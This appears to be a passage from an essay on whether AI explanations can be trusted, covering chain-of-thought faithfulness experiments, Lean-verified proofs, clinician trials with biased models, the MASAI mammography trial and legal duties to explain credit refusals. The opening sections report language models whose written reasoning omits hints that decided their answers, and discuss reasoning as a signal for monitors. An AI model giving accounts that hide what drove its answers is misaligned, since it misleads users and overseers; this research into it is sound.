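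They reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80 percent of the relevant cases counted as unfaithful. Then they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases, and in one setting in 60 percent. The written reasoning had affected those answers even though it never mentioned the hint. A further analysis found that the hint affected the answers partly by changing the written reasoning.

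This is good evidence that chain of thought contributes to the model's answer. It is less reassuring for someone who has to rely on the reasoning. If a professor's remark biases the reasoning towards a wrong answer, and the reasoning then leads to that answer, the reader sees a series of apparently independent reasons with no mention of the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava also had each model reason through the same question many times. If the reasoning merely lacked room for the hint, they expected some attempts to mention it. With the professor hint, one model had close to a 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 50 percent, and for hints hidden in data or marked by black squares, extra attempts hardly helped. The 90 percent is also less impressive than it sounds. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of mentioning the hint, then

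1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.9, which gives p ≈ 0.13.

A user normally reads one attempt, and at that rate about seven in eight would leave out the fact that decided the answer.

An omission doesn't prove an account false, but how much it matters depends on what is missing. It may be harmless to leave out one laboratory value among thirty, but not the only reason the answer changed. A weaker standard may be enough for people who monitor AI systems. Young describes the argument that reasoning is useful to them if it tends to reveal dangerous behaviour, however badly it describes the rest. He also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. That model's reasoning would serve a monitor looking for harmful influences fairly well, but not a doctor who wanted to know where a correct diagnosis came from.

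### Reasons for medical answers

Planted hints are artificial, so other researchers change facts that are already in the question. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) did this with medical questions, using 50 responses per question. It compared how much changing each fact about a patient affected a model's answer with how often the model's explanations mentioned that fact. On one question, the patient's mental state on arrival had one of the largest effects on a model's answer, yet only about a tenth of its explanations mentioned it. GPT-3.5's explanations had a moderate faithfulness score of 0.50, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.18 to 0.77. The two more capable models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored lower. All three models are old by now, but the result is a reason not to assume that more capable models give more faithful explanations.

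*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On 150 questions from a medical licensing exam, correct answers often came with less faithful reasons than wrong ones. Some of this may be because easy cases often contain several clues that each settle the diagnosis. Removing the clue the model cited then leaves the answer unchanged, and the test marks the reason as unfaithful. Even so, a hospital can't take a high exam score as evidence that the model's stated reasons are the real ones. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) treats a wrong answer with a persuasive rationale as the greater concern, since it can mislead patients who can't check it.

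### Proofs that a machine can check

Faithfulness matters when people want to know about the model itself, such as whether it used race, whether a stray remark swayed it, or whether it will make the same mistake tomorrow. For questions about the world, a reason that people can check for themselves may be enough, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

Mathematics has the best way of checking a language model's reasoning. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI announced the result on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The models produced the final proof on 18 October and translated it into Lean, a programming language for proofs, the next day, according to *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, a news report by the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна. A small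 part of Lean called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and an error in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

People can rely on the kernel without understanding the model or even the proof. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that no human could read that much, but the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared full confidence in the proof the day after Alpöge announced it. A Lean certificate is also just as reliable without an account of how the model found the proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that 42 percent of the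 results OpenAI released on 6 October came with a complete certificate, while only ten results came with a summary of the model's attempts.

People still have to check that the theorem in Lean means the same as the original problem. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, which may run to thousands of pages when the statement takes only one.

Lean also certifies only the Lean proof, and not the one written in ordinary language beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement with a faulty proof. The statement was that

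x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1,

and the proof relied on factoring the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That can't be right, because at x = 0 the factored form gives −1 and the original gives 1. Asked to turn this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have believed the faulty version.

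Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For example, one estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But Lean has not checked the four-derivative estimate, so a mathematician who wants to reuse it has to check it by hand.

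A certificate doesn't give anyone understanding, either. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that another of OpenAI's papers has pages of routine preparation but presents its main idea without comment, and that the Lean proof doesn't help him understand it. OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as raw research data, which experts have yet to turn into understanding. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true doesn't have to wait for that work.

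### Checking a rationale about a patient

No program can check a forecast about a person in this way, because facts about a patient don't logically imply what will happen to him. But many of the statements in a rationale can be checked one at a time. Suppose a language model reads the record of a man on an ordinary ward and warns that he may need intensive care. The table goes through its rationale, which is made up for this example.

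| Sentence in the rationale | Can staff check it? |
|---|---|
| "His breathing rate is 26, his oxygen saturation 93 percent and his pulse 115." | Yes, from the chart or at the bedside. |
| "The night nurse wrote, 'Looks grey, says he feels worse.'" | Yes. A program can search the notes for those words. |
| "His NEWS total is 7." | Yes, by adding the points (3 + 2 + 2, if his other signs score nothing). |
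| "About one patient in five with a total that high deteriorates." | Yes, from a validation study, though the rate on this ward may differ. |
| "He has no history of lung disease." | Partly. Someone can search the record, but the record may be incomplete. |
| "The infection is probably spreading." | Not from the record. A doctor has to examine him or order tests. |
| "He has a 60 percent chance of needing intensive care by tomorrow." | Not for one patient. The hospital can check such estimates over many patients. |
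| "The nurse's remark counted most in this estimate." | Not by reading. Someone has to delete the remark and run the model again. |

The first four sentences could all be true without supporting the warning as stated. In the Yale data, 22 percent of the alarms at a NEWS total of 7 were correct, so the checked facts suggest a risk of around 22 percent. The rationale doesn't establish what raised the estimate to 60 percent. The nurse's remark may be a good reason for a higher estimate, but nobody has shown that it nearly triples the risk. A doctor who confirms the first four sentences and then accepts the 60 percent hasn't checked whether the increase is justified.

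Staff can test the last sentence by running the model with and without the remark. If the estimate falls from 60 to 25 percent without it, the remark did count for a lot. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so one run of each isn't enough. *Walk the Talk?* collected 50 for this reason.

None of these checks would reveal a fact that the rationale leaves out. If a physiotherapist had walked the man up a flight of stairs just before somebody measured his pulse and breathing, the rationale could omit this and every sentence about his vital signs would still be accurate. The hospital can reduce this risk by requiring the model to quote the best evidence for and against its warning, but a model that missed the physiotherapist's note the first time may miss it again.

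A lender's rationale can similarly combine checkable facts with a prediction. A credit bureau can confirm that an applicant missed three payments, and anyone can recalculate the ratio of her debts to her income. The rationale may also include the claim that she is likely to default. Those facts don't prove that claim, and if the lender refuses her the loan, nobody will find out whether she would have repaid it.

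## Testing the model together with its users

A hospital can validate a model, correct its probabilities and check its stated reasons, and still not know how well its doctors will perform when they use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those who couldn't scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

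The outcome depends on the cases where the doctor and the model disagree. Suppose that in 100 cases both are right in 70, only the model is right in 14, only the doctor is right in 12, and both are wrong in 4. The model alone would score 84 and the doctor alone 82. If she follows the model in a share r of the cases where only it is right, and in a share s of the cases where only she is right, she will score

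70 + 14r + 12(1 − s).

That can be anything from 70 to 96. Over-reliance means s is high, so she abandons right answers to follow wrong advice. Validation measures neither r nor s, so researchers have to observe people using the model.

Researchers test a model together with its users in three main ways. In a laboratory task, hundreds of volunteers answer questions with known answers. Researchers can change one detail of the display at a time, but the volunteers' mistakes have few consequences for them. In a vignette study, clinicians diagnose patients from written records and scans without being able to examine them. In a randomised trial of outcomes, researchers assign real patients to care with or without the model and record what happens to them. These trials are the most relevant to a hospital, but they are slow and can compare only a few options.

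### Readable models and unusual apartments

Readable and opaque models usually differ in accuracy as well as form, which makes it hard to tell what readability contributes. In four experiments for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 online volunteers estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some could see the model's formula, with either two or eight inputs, and others saw only the inputs and the prediction. All versions made the same prediction for nearly every apartment, which removed the difference in accuracy.

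Volunteers who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than volunteers who saw the eight-input black box. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better, on average, if they had copied the model.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could read the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. This raises doubts about Rudin's main argument for readable models, that a reader can combine the score with facts it leaves out. People who could read the two-input formula could see that it left out the number of bedrooms, which was shown on the screen.

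Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, volunteers wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It also disappeared in the fourth experiment when a message warned volunteers that the apartment was unusual. A hospital could use either remedy, for example by having a doctor record her own diagnosis before she sees the model's prediction.

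The volunteers were not experts, and a nurse who adds up NEWS points every day may notice more than someone pricing a dozen apartments. The experiments also support using readable models to design test cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartment to invent because they had seen the large weight on bathrooms in the formula. A developer can look for such cases before anyone uses the model, and has more time to do so than a user.

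### Explanations that raise acceptance of any advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, re-examined many early experiments in which explanations seemed to help people use a model. They found that the model alone would have done better than people using it with explanations.

| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with model and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
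| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Guessing someone's income bracket (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition in meals (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen (AUROC) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

When the model is this much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer law-school admission questions.

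On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the model 84 percent. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent, better than either alone. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the model reached 88 percent, and explanations brought no significant improvement on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Similarly, raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 and s from 0.3 to 0.4 in the earlier example only moves the score from 89.6 to 89.8.

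Better explanations didn't solve the problem. For the law questions, Bansal and colleagues wrote a short argument for each answer, including the wrong ones, and people still did no better than when they saw only the model's confidence. A good argument for a wrong answer is still persuasive, which is a reason for caution about the fluent rationales that language models write. The researchers also tried showing the argument for the model's second choice whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed less often with doubtful advice, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly.

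On the book reviews, however, people who saw an explanation of the model's answer did about 5 percent better when the model was wrong.

### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a vignette study with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without a model, they were right 73 percent of the time. They then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw a heatmap of the chest X-ray with each prediction.

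The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73 percent baseline, in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, with a heatmap that highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice the bias and disregard the prediction. But clinicians' accuracy fell, mostly because they diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have.

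The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the study doesn't rule out a useful effect. But even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points worse off than with no model.

By these estimates, a model with heatmaps would raise average accuracy if fewer than about a third of its predictions were biased, since 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1) ≈ 0.33. Without heatmaps, the limit would be about a fifth. Even if average accuracy rose, the patients over 80 would not benefit, because they would get the biased prediction every time.

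Clinicians in a web survey can't examine the patient, and three biased cases gave them little chance to learn that something was wrong, but later research has not overturned the result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 percent, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for clarity and trust, but a survey of opinions can't show whether the predictions justify that trust.

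Some studies report that explanations help, but this result can depend on the study design. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so an explanation that made people accept all advice would have scored very well. Training may not be enough to protect users from wrong advice. Sánchez cites a trial in which such advice misled doctors who had been taught about AI.

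### Giving people prediction sets

A longer prediction set indicates that the model is less certain, but doesn't explain why. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people can use this information. They gave volunteers three tasks: naming an object photographed from an odd angle and shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set that varied in length. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

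People given conformal sets were more accurate on every task than people given three fixed answers. On the emotion task, their accuracy was 59.1 percent, compared with 55.4 percent for people given fixed answers. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, and longer sets with the same coverage helped less.

The model's top answer alone was right 67.2 percent of the time for emotions, well above people's accuracy with either list. It also beat assisted people at classifying names, but not at recognising objects. The comparison is slightly unfair to the volunteers, because they couldn't see which answer in the set the model preferred. For a few objects that the model recognised badly, such as bandages and batteries, its sets tended to make people less accurate than they were alone.

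*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result. In the study, 600 people each chose labels for 16 photographs from a very large list. Some people saw no predictions, some saw the model's top answer or top ten with probabilities, and some saw a conformal set. On ordinary images, the sets were no better than the top answers and sometimes worse. They helped somewhat on images that the researchers had blurred or covered with artificial snow and frost, where the model's probabilities were less reliable. The sets for difficult images could contain dozens of labels.

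The two studies compared the sets with different alternatives, which may help reconcile their results. Cresswell and colleagues used fixed lists that gave no hint of the model's confidence, while Zhang and colleagues used lists that included probabilities. People may therefore benefit from any accurate signal of the model's uncertainty, and a set may add little where good probabilities are available.

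*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) identifies a related problem: the best way to use a prediction set is underdefined. A doctor who knows that the probability of a blood clot is 19 percent can compare that with her treatment threshold. If she knows only that the set contains pneumonia, heart failure and a clot, and that such sets include the correct diagnosis 90 percent of the time on average, she can't tell whether the clot's probability is above her threshold.

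### The MASAI mammography trial

Laboratory tasks and vignettes can't show what happens to patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which followed patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their screening mammograms.

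In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, a commercial AI program called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the images, but the radiologists could not follow the calculation behind a mark or a score.

An earlier analysis had found that screening detected more cancers in the AI-supported group, while radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. A higher count does not prove that screening is better, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm and the new method could still be missing dangerous ones. The main outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last round.

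| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. The margin was 20 percent, so AI-supported reading would pass if the trial could rule out a ratio of interval cancer rates of 1.20 or more. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The method passed because the top of the interval was just under 1.20.

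### Why the trial does not show a 12 percent reduction

A ratio of 0.88 means a rate 12 percent lower, and that figure appeared in headlines such as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the head of a breast imaging unit called the reduction clinically relevant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12 percent fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, which correctly describes what happened in the trial. Saying that AI *cuts* interval cancers implies that the method caused the difference and would do so again.

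The trial can't support that claim, because the confidence interval includes 1, the value for no difference. A rough calculation shows how easily chance could be responsible. The difference between the groups was 11 cancers, and if the two methods were equally good, the standard deviation of that difference would be about

√(82 + 93) ≈ 13.

A gap of 11 or more in either direction would then occur in about four trials in ten, consistent with the published p-value of 0.41. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute reduction of 0.21 per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

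A real reduction of 12 percent or more is still quite possible. But interval cancers are so rare that a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000. The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These comparisons were descriptive, so they are suggestive at most.

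The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it doesn't show that fewer cancers were missed. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI-supported group had had the same interval rate as the standard group, its sensitivity would still have been

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) ≈ 78%.

Most of the rise therefore comes from the extra cancers found. Screening found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. The remaining cancers might have been found at a later screening, in which case finding them early may have helped, or they might never have caused harm, which would make them cases of overdiagnosis. Lund University reports that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the European panel takes this as a sign of real benefit.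 But Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Breast radiologists are scarce, so a method that cuts their reading by 44 percent is still worth having even if it finds no more of the dangerous cancers. Whether the non-inferiority margin was strict enough is a matter of judgement. A 20 percent increase in interval cancers would have meant about one more for every 2,800 women screened.

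### What carries over to another clinic

The trial establishes that Swedish radiologists using this version of Transpara, in this workflow, did not have an interval cancer rate 20 percent higher than with double reading. Nobody had to understand the program's calculations to establish this, as London predicted when he compared models with drugs. But the result depends on the setting as well as the program. Science Media Centre Spain's expert notes that MASAI used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists, in one country's health service. The trial collected no data on race or ethnicity.

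The question a study answers depends on the workflow it tests. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, covers MASAI and two other prospective studies. In one, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and the ratio of cancers found was 1.04. In the other, Korean radiologists who already read mammograms alone found 13.8 percent more cancers with AI support. The pooled ratio for all three studies was 1.13, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.55, but the meta-analysis advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

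The software also changes. MASAI used Transpara 1.7, and clinics have had access to version 2.1 since December 2024. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian examinations in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

| Share given the top score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
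| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| False alarms by radiologists | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The newer version ranks cases better, with an AUROC of 0.928 against 0.908. In MASAI's workflow it would send about 5 percent more examinations to a second radiologist, including more of those that had previously led to false alarms. The figure for interval cancers is almost unchanged, although 23 of the 200 rose to a score of 10 and 24 dropped below it. MASAI didn't test version 2.1, though it is reasonable to expect it to do at least as well as 1.7. A clinic that installs version 2.1 should check its scores on local images and keep counting interval cancers.

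A trial of assisted reading also can't show how people's skills change once they are used to the help. The best available hint comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a trial with 685 patients, software that pointed out possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. But in a separate before-and-after study that Sánchez describes, the rate in examinations without software fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after doctors had used such software routinely. Other things may have changed over that period, so the study doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. A hospital could test whether they do by switching the software off for a random sample of examinations.

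### Do readable models serve patients better when they are less accurate?

Hatherley and colleagues argued that a less accurate readable model may help patients more than a more accurate opaque one, because doctors will trust it and act on it. None of these studies compares two such models, so none tests the claim directly. MASAI shows that an opaque model can be useful, but it had no group with a readable model, so it doesn't show that a readable one would have been worse.

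Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in their experiments that people moved their estimates no further towards a readable model's predictions than towards a black box's. If readability doesn't make people follow good advice more often, it can't compensate for less accurate advice. But they didn't study whether people would choose to adopt a model in the first place, and a hospital's doctors may refuse to use an opaque one. Readability could more plausibly compensate for lower accuracy there, but this argument needs evidence from the doctors concerned.

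A trial could in principle show whether eCART prevents more deaths than NEWS, by assigning some wards to each score and comparing deaths. In the Yale figures, eCART correctly flagged four more patients per 1,000 admissions than NEWS. If one correct alarm in ten saved a life, and 20 patients in 1,000 died, the trial would have to detect a difference of 0.4 deaths per 1,000. That would require about two million admissions for each score, and more because patients on the same ward have similar care.

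A hospital can measure how staff respond to alarms with far fewer patients. It can record how often staff examine a patient within, say, half an hour of a correct alarm, and how often a false alarm leads to needless treatment. If staff acted on 80 percent of correct NEWS alarms and 70 percent of correct eCART alarms, as in the earlier hypothetical, about 300 correct alarms for each score would be enough to detect the difference four times in five. At the Yale rates, collecting that many would take fewer than 10,000 admissions for each score.

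## The reasons owed to the person affected

A lender can validate its model thoroughly and still owe a refused applicant an explanation. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people, and 20 of their credit files include debts that belong to someone with a similar name. Those 20 mistakes would hardly change the model's measured accuracy, and validation would not identify them. But if the lender tells one of those 20 applicants that it refused her because of missed payments on a car loan, she can answer that she has never had a car loan.

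Reasons also help people whose files are correct. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people who don't know why a company decided against them can't challenge an unfair or discriminatory decision. Some also want to know what to change before they apply again. A loan applicant needs to know which facts the lender used if she wants to correct a mistake, which facts counted against her if she wants to contest the decision, and what would have been enough if she wants to do better next time. A prisoner refused parole partly because of his age at first arrest can't change that fact, but he can check it and argue that it should count for less.

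One objection to giving people reasons is that they will game any rule they know about. If a lender reveals that recent credit applications lower the score, borrowers can space them out without becoming any more likely to repay. That is a reason to choose inputs that people can't easily change without changing their risk, and perhaps to withhold exact weights, but it doesn't justify withholding the facts in someone's own file.

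### Whether people meet the same standard

A more serious objection is that human decision-makers rarely give such reasons. A loan officer may reject an applicant for his manner and then cite his debts. London made a similar point about doctors, and Lipton about college admissions. On this view, asking more of software than of people is a double standard, and it could prevent the use of a model that treats applicants better than the officer did.

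The objection works against a demand for a complete account of a model's calculations, since nobody asks loan officers to explain what their neurons did. It is weaker against a demand for the facts that decided the case. Loan officers have a duty to state those facts honestly, and if they fail to, that doesn't excuse a lender that replaces them with a model from doing so.

There are also grounds for asking more of software than of a loan officer in some respects. One is that many lenders can use the same model. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse only one good applicant in 1,000. If they buy the same score and use the same threshold, all three refuse one in ten. Another is that an officer can take account of what an applicant tells her, such as that a new job starts on Monday, whereas a model with no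 input for that information can't.

Software is also easier to test than a loan officer. A lender can resubmit an application to a model with one fact changed, but it can't make an officer forget a file and judge it afresh. So it is fair to expect the same kind of reasons for decisions by either, and better evidence that the model's reasons are true.

### Refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles refused applicants to a statement of reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal and to be specific, according to WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*. Under the regulation, it isn't enough to tell applicants that they fell short of a qualifying score or of the lender's internal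 standards.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to relate to factors the lender actually scored. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repayment. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The commentary also suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

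The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, has issued two circulars on complex models. In the first, from 2022, it said that lenders had to give precise reasons even if their model was too complex for them to identify any, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), it said that lenders couldn't tick the nearest item on its sample forms' checklist of common reasons if that didn't accurately describe why they had refused credit.

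CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the act and the regulation, neither of which has an exception for complex models. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but notices of refusal are not among the three main areas of change listed in Financial Services Perspectives (2026). A lender that can't find out why its model refused someone therefore still can't comply.

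One of the April changes makes discrimination harder to challenge. The bureau now holds that ECOA doesn't allow claims of *disparate impact*, which allege that a neutral rule harms one group more than others without good reason. Such claims usually rely on statistics about many applicants. Individual notices can't make up for the loss of these claims, because a woman who learns that her credit history was too short can't tell how often the same rule excludes women.

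The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only creditors, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers anyone who decides against a person because of a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers (Federal Register, 2024, footnote). Anyone who does so must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the person about the right to get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it.

### One refused applicant

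Suppose a lender scores applicants on five factors, with up to 20 points for each, and approves anyone with at least 60. One applicant scores 44, and the model estimates her chance of default at 15 percent. The lender earns $1 on a repaid loan for every $9 it loses on a default, so it refuses anyone whose risk is above 10 percent.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed or among all applicants.

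| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed (her shortfall) | Average, all applicants (her shortfall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 4 | 12 (8) | 15 (11) |
| Length of credit history | 6 | 13 (7) | 12 (6) |
| Debts compared with income | 10 | 13 (3) | 17 (7) |
| Time in current job | 12 | 11 (none) | 13 (1) |
| Recent credit applications | 12 | 11 (none) | 13 (1) |
| Total | 44 | 60 | 70 |

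Both methods rank missed payments first, but they differ on which factor comes second. A lender that gave only two reasons could lawfully name either method's second factor. If it gives three, the applicant's notice will read "missed payments, length of credit history, debts compared with income".

These reasons are specific and true, and they would let her spot a mistake in her file. But she wouldn't learn from them that she fell 16 points short, or that a clean payment record alone would have been enough (44 − 4 + 20 = 60), while a perfect mark for credit history would have brought her only to 58 and one for debts only to 54. She might spend a year paying off her debts when the missed payments mattered more.

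The notice also doesn't show that the lender expects most people like her to repay. If the model is well calibrated, 85 of every 100 applicants with her score would repay. The lender refuses them because of its profit margin, which is as much a cause of her refusal as her missed payments. She also can't learn from the notice whether anyone has tested the model on people like her.

With an opaque model, the lender has no points to compare. The commentary accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar, so a lender might calculate Shapley values against applicants who only just passed. But explanation methods often rank the same inputs differently. A second model built to imitate the first can also attribute a decision to an input that the first never used, which would breach the rule that reasons must relate to factors actually scored. American law doesn't require a readable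 credit model, but a lender that has one can comply more easily and prove that it complied.

### A ten-euro phone contract

The European Union's main ruling on what a company must explain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

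Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and refused to say more because the rest was a trade secret. The information it gave her even suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found that the company had not told her enough, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the decision. The court that heard her next complaint appointed an expert, who thought she should get the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. He also wanted the company to list other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

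The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, so that she can give her side and contest the result. The company must explain this even if the process is complex. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company could instead say how much a change in the person's data would have changed the outcome.

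That is a counterfactual explanation, which in the American example would tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had missed no payments. Her notice left this out. The explanation would not tell her which other facts counted, so a company that offered a single convenient counterfactual might not have explained how it used her data. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out an account that merely sounds plausible, although the court didn't discuss post hoc methods or how to test them.

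The ruling gives limited support to people who want readable models. A company with an opaque model can comply if it can explain each decision truthfully, and just sending the formula of a readable model isn't enough.

The court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. It also held that EU law rules out an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Submitting the information to an authority or court also lets someone other than the company check whether the explanation is true. CK could hardly have done that herself, because the first account she received contradicted the refusal.

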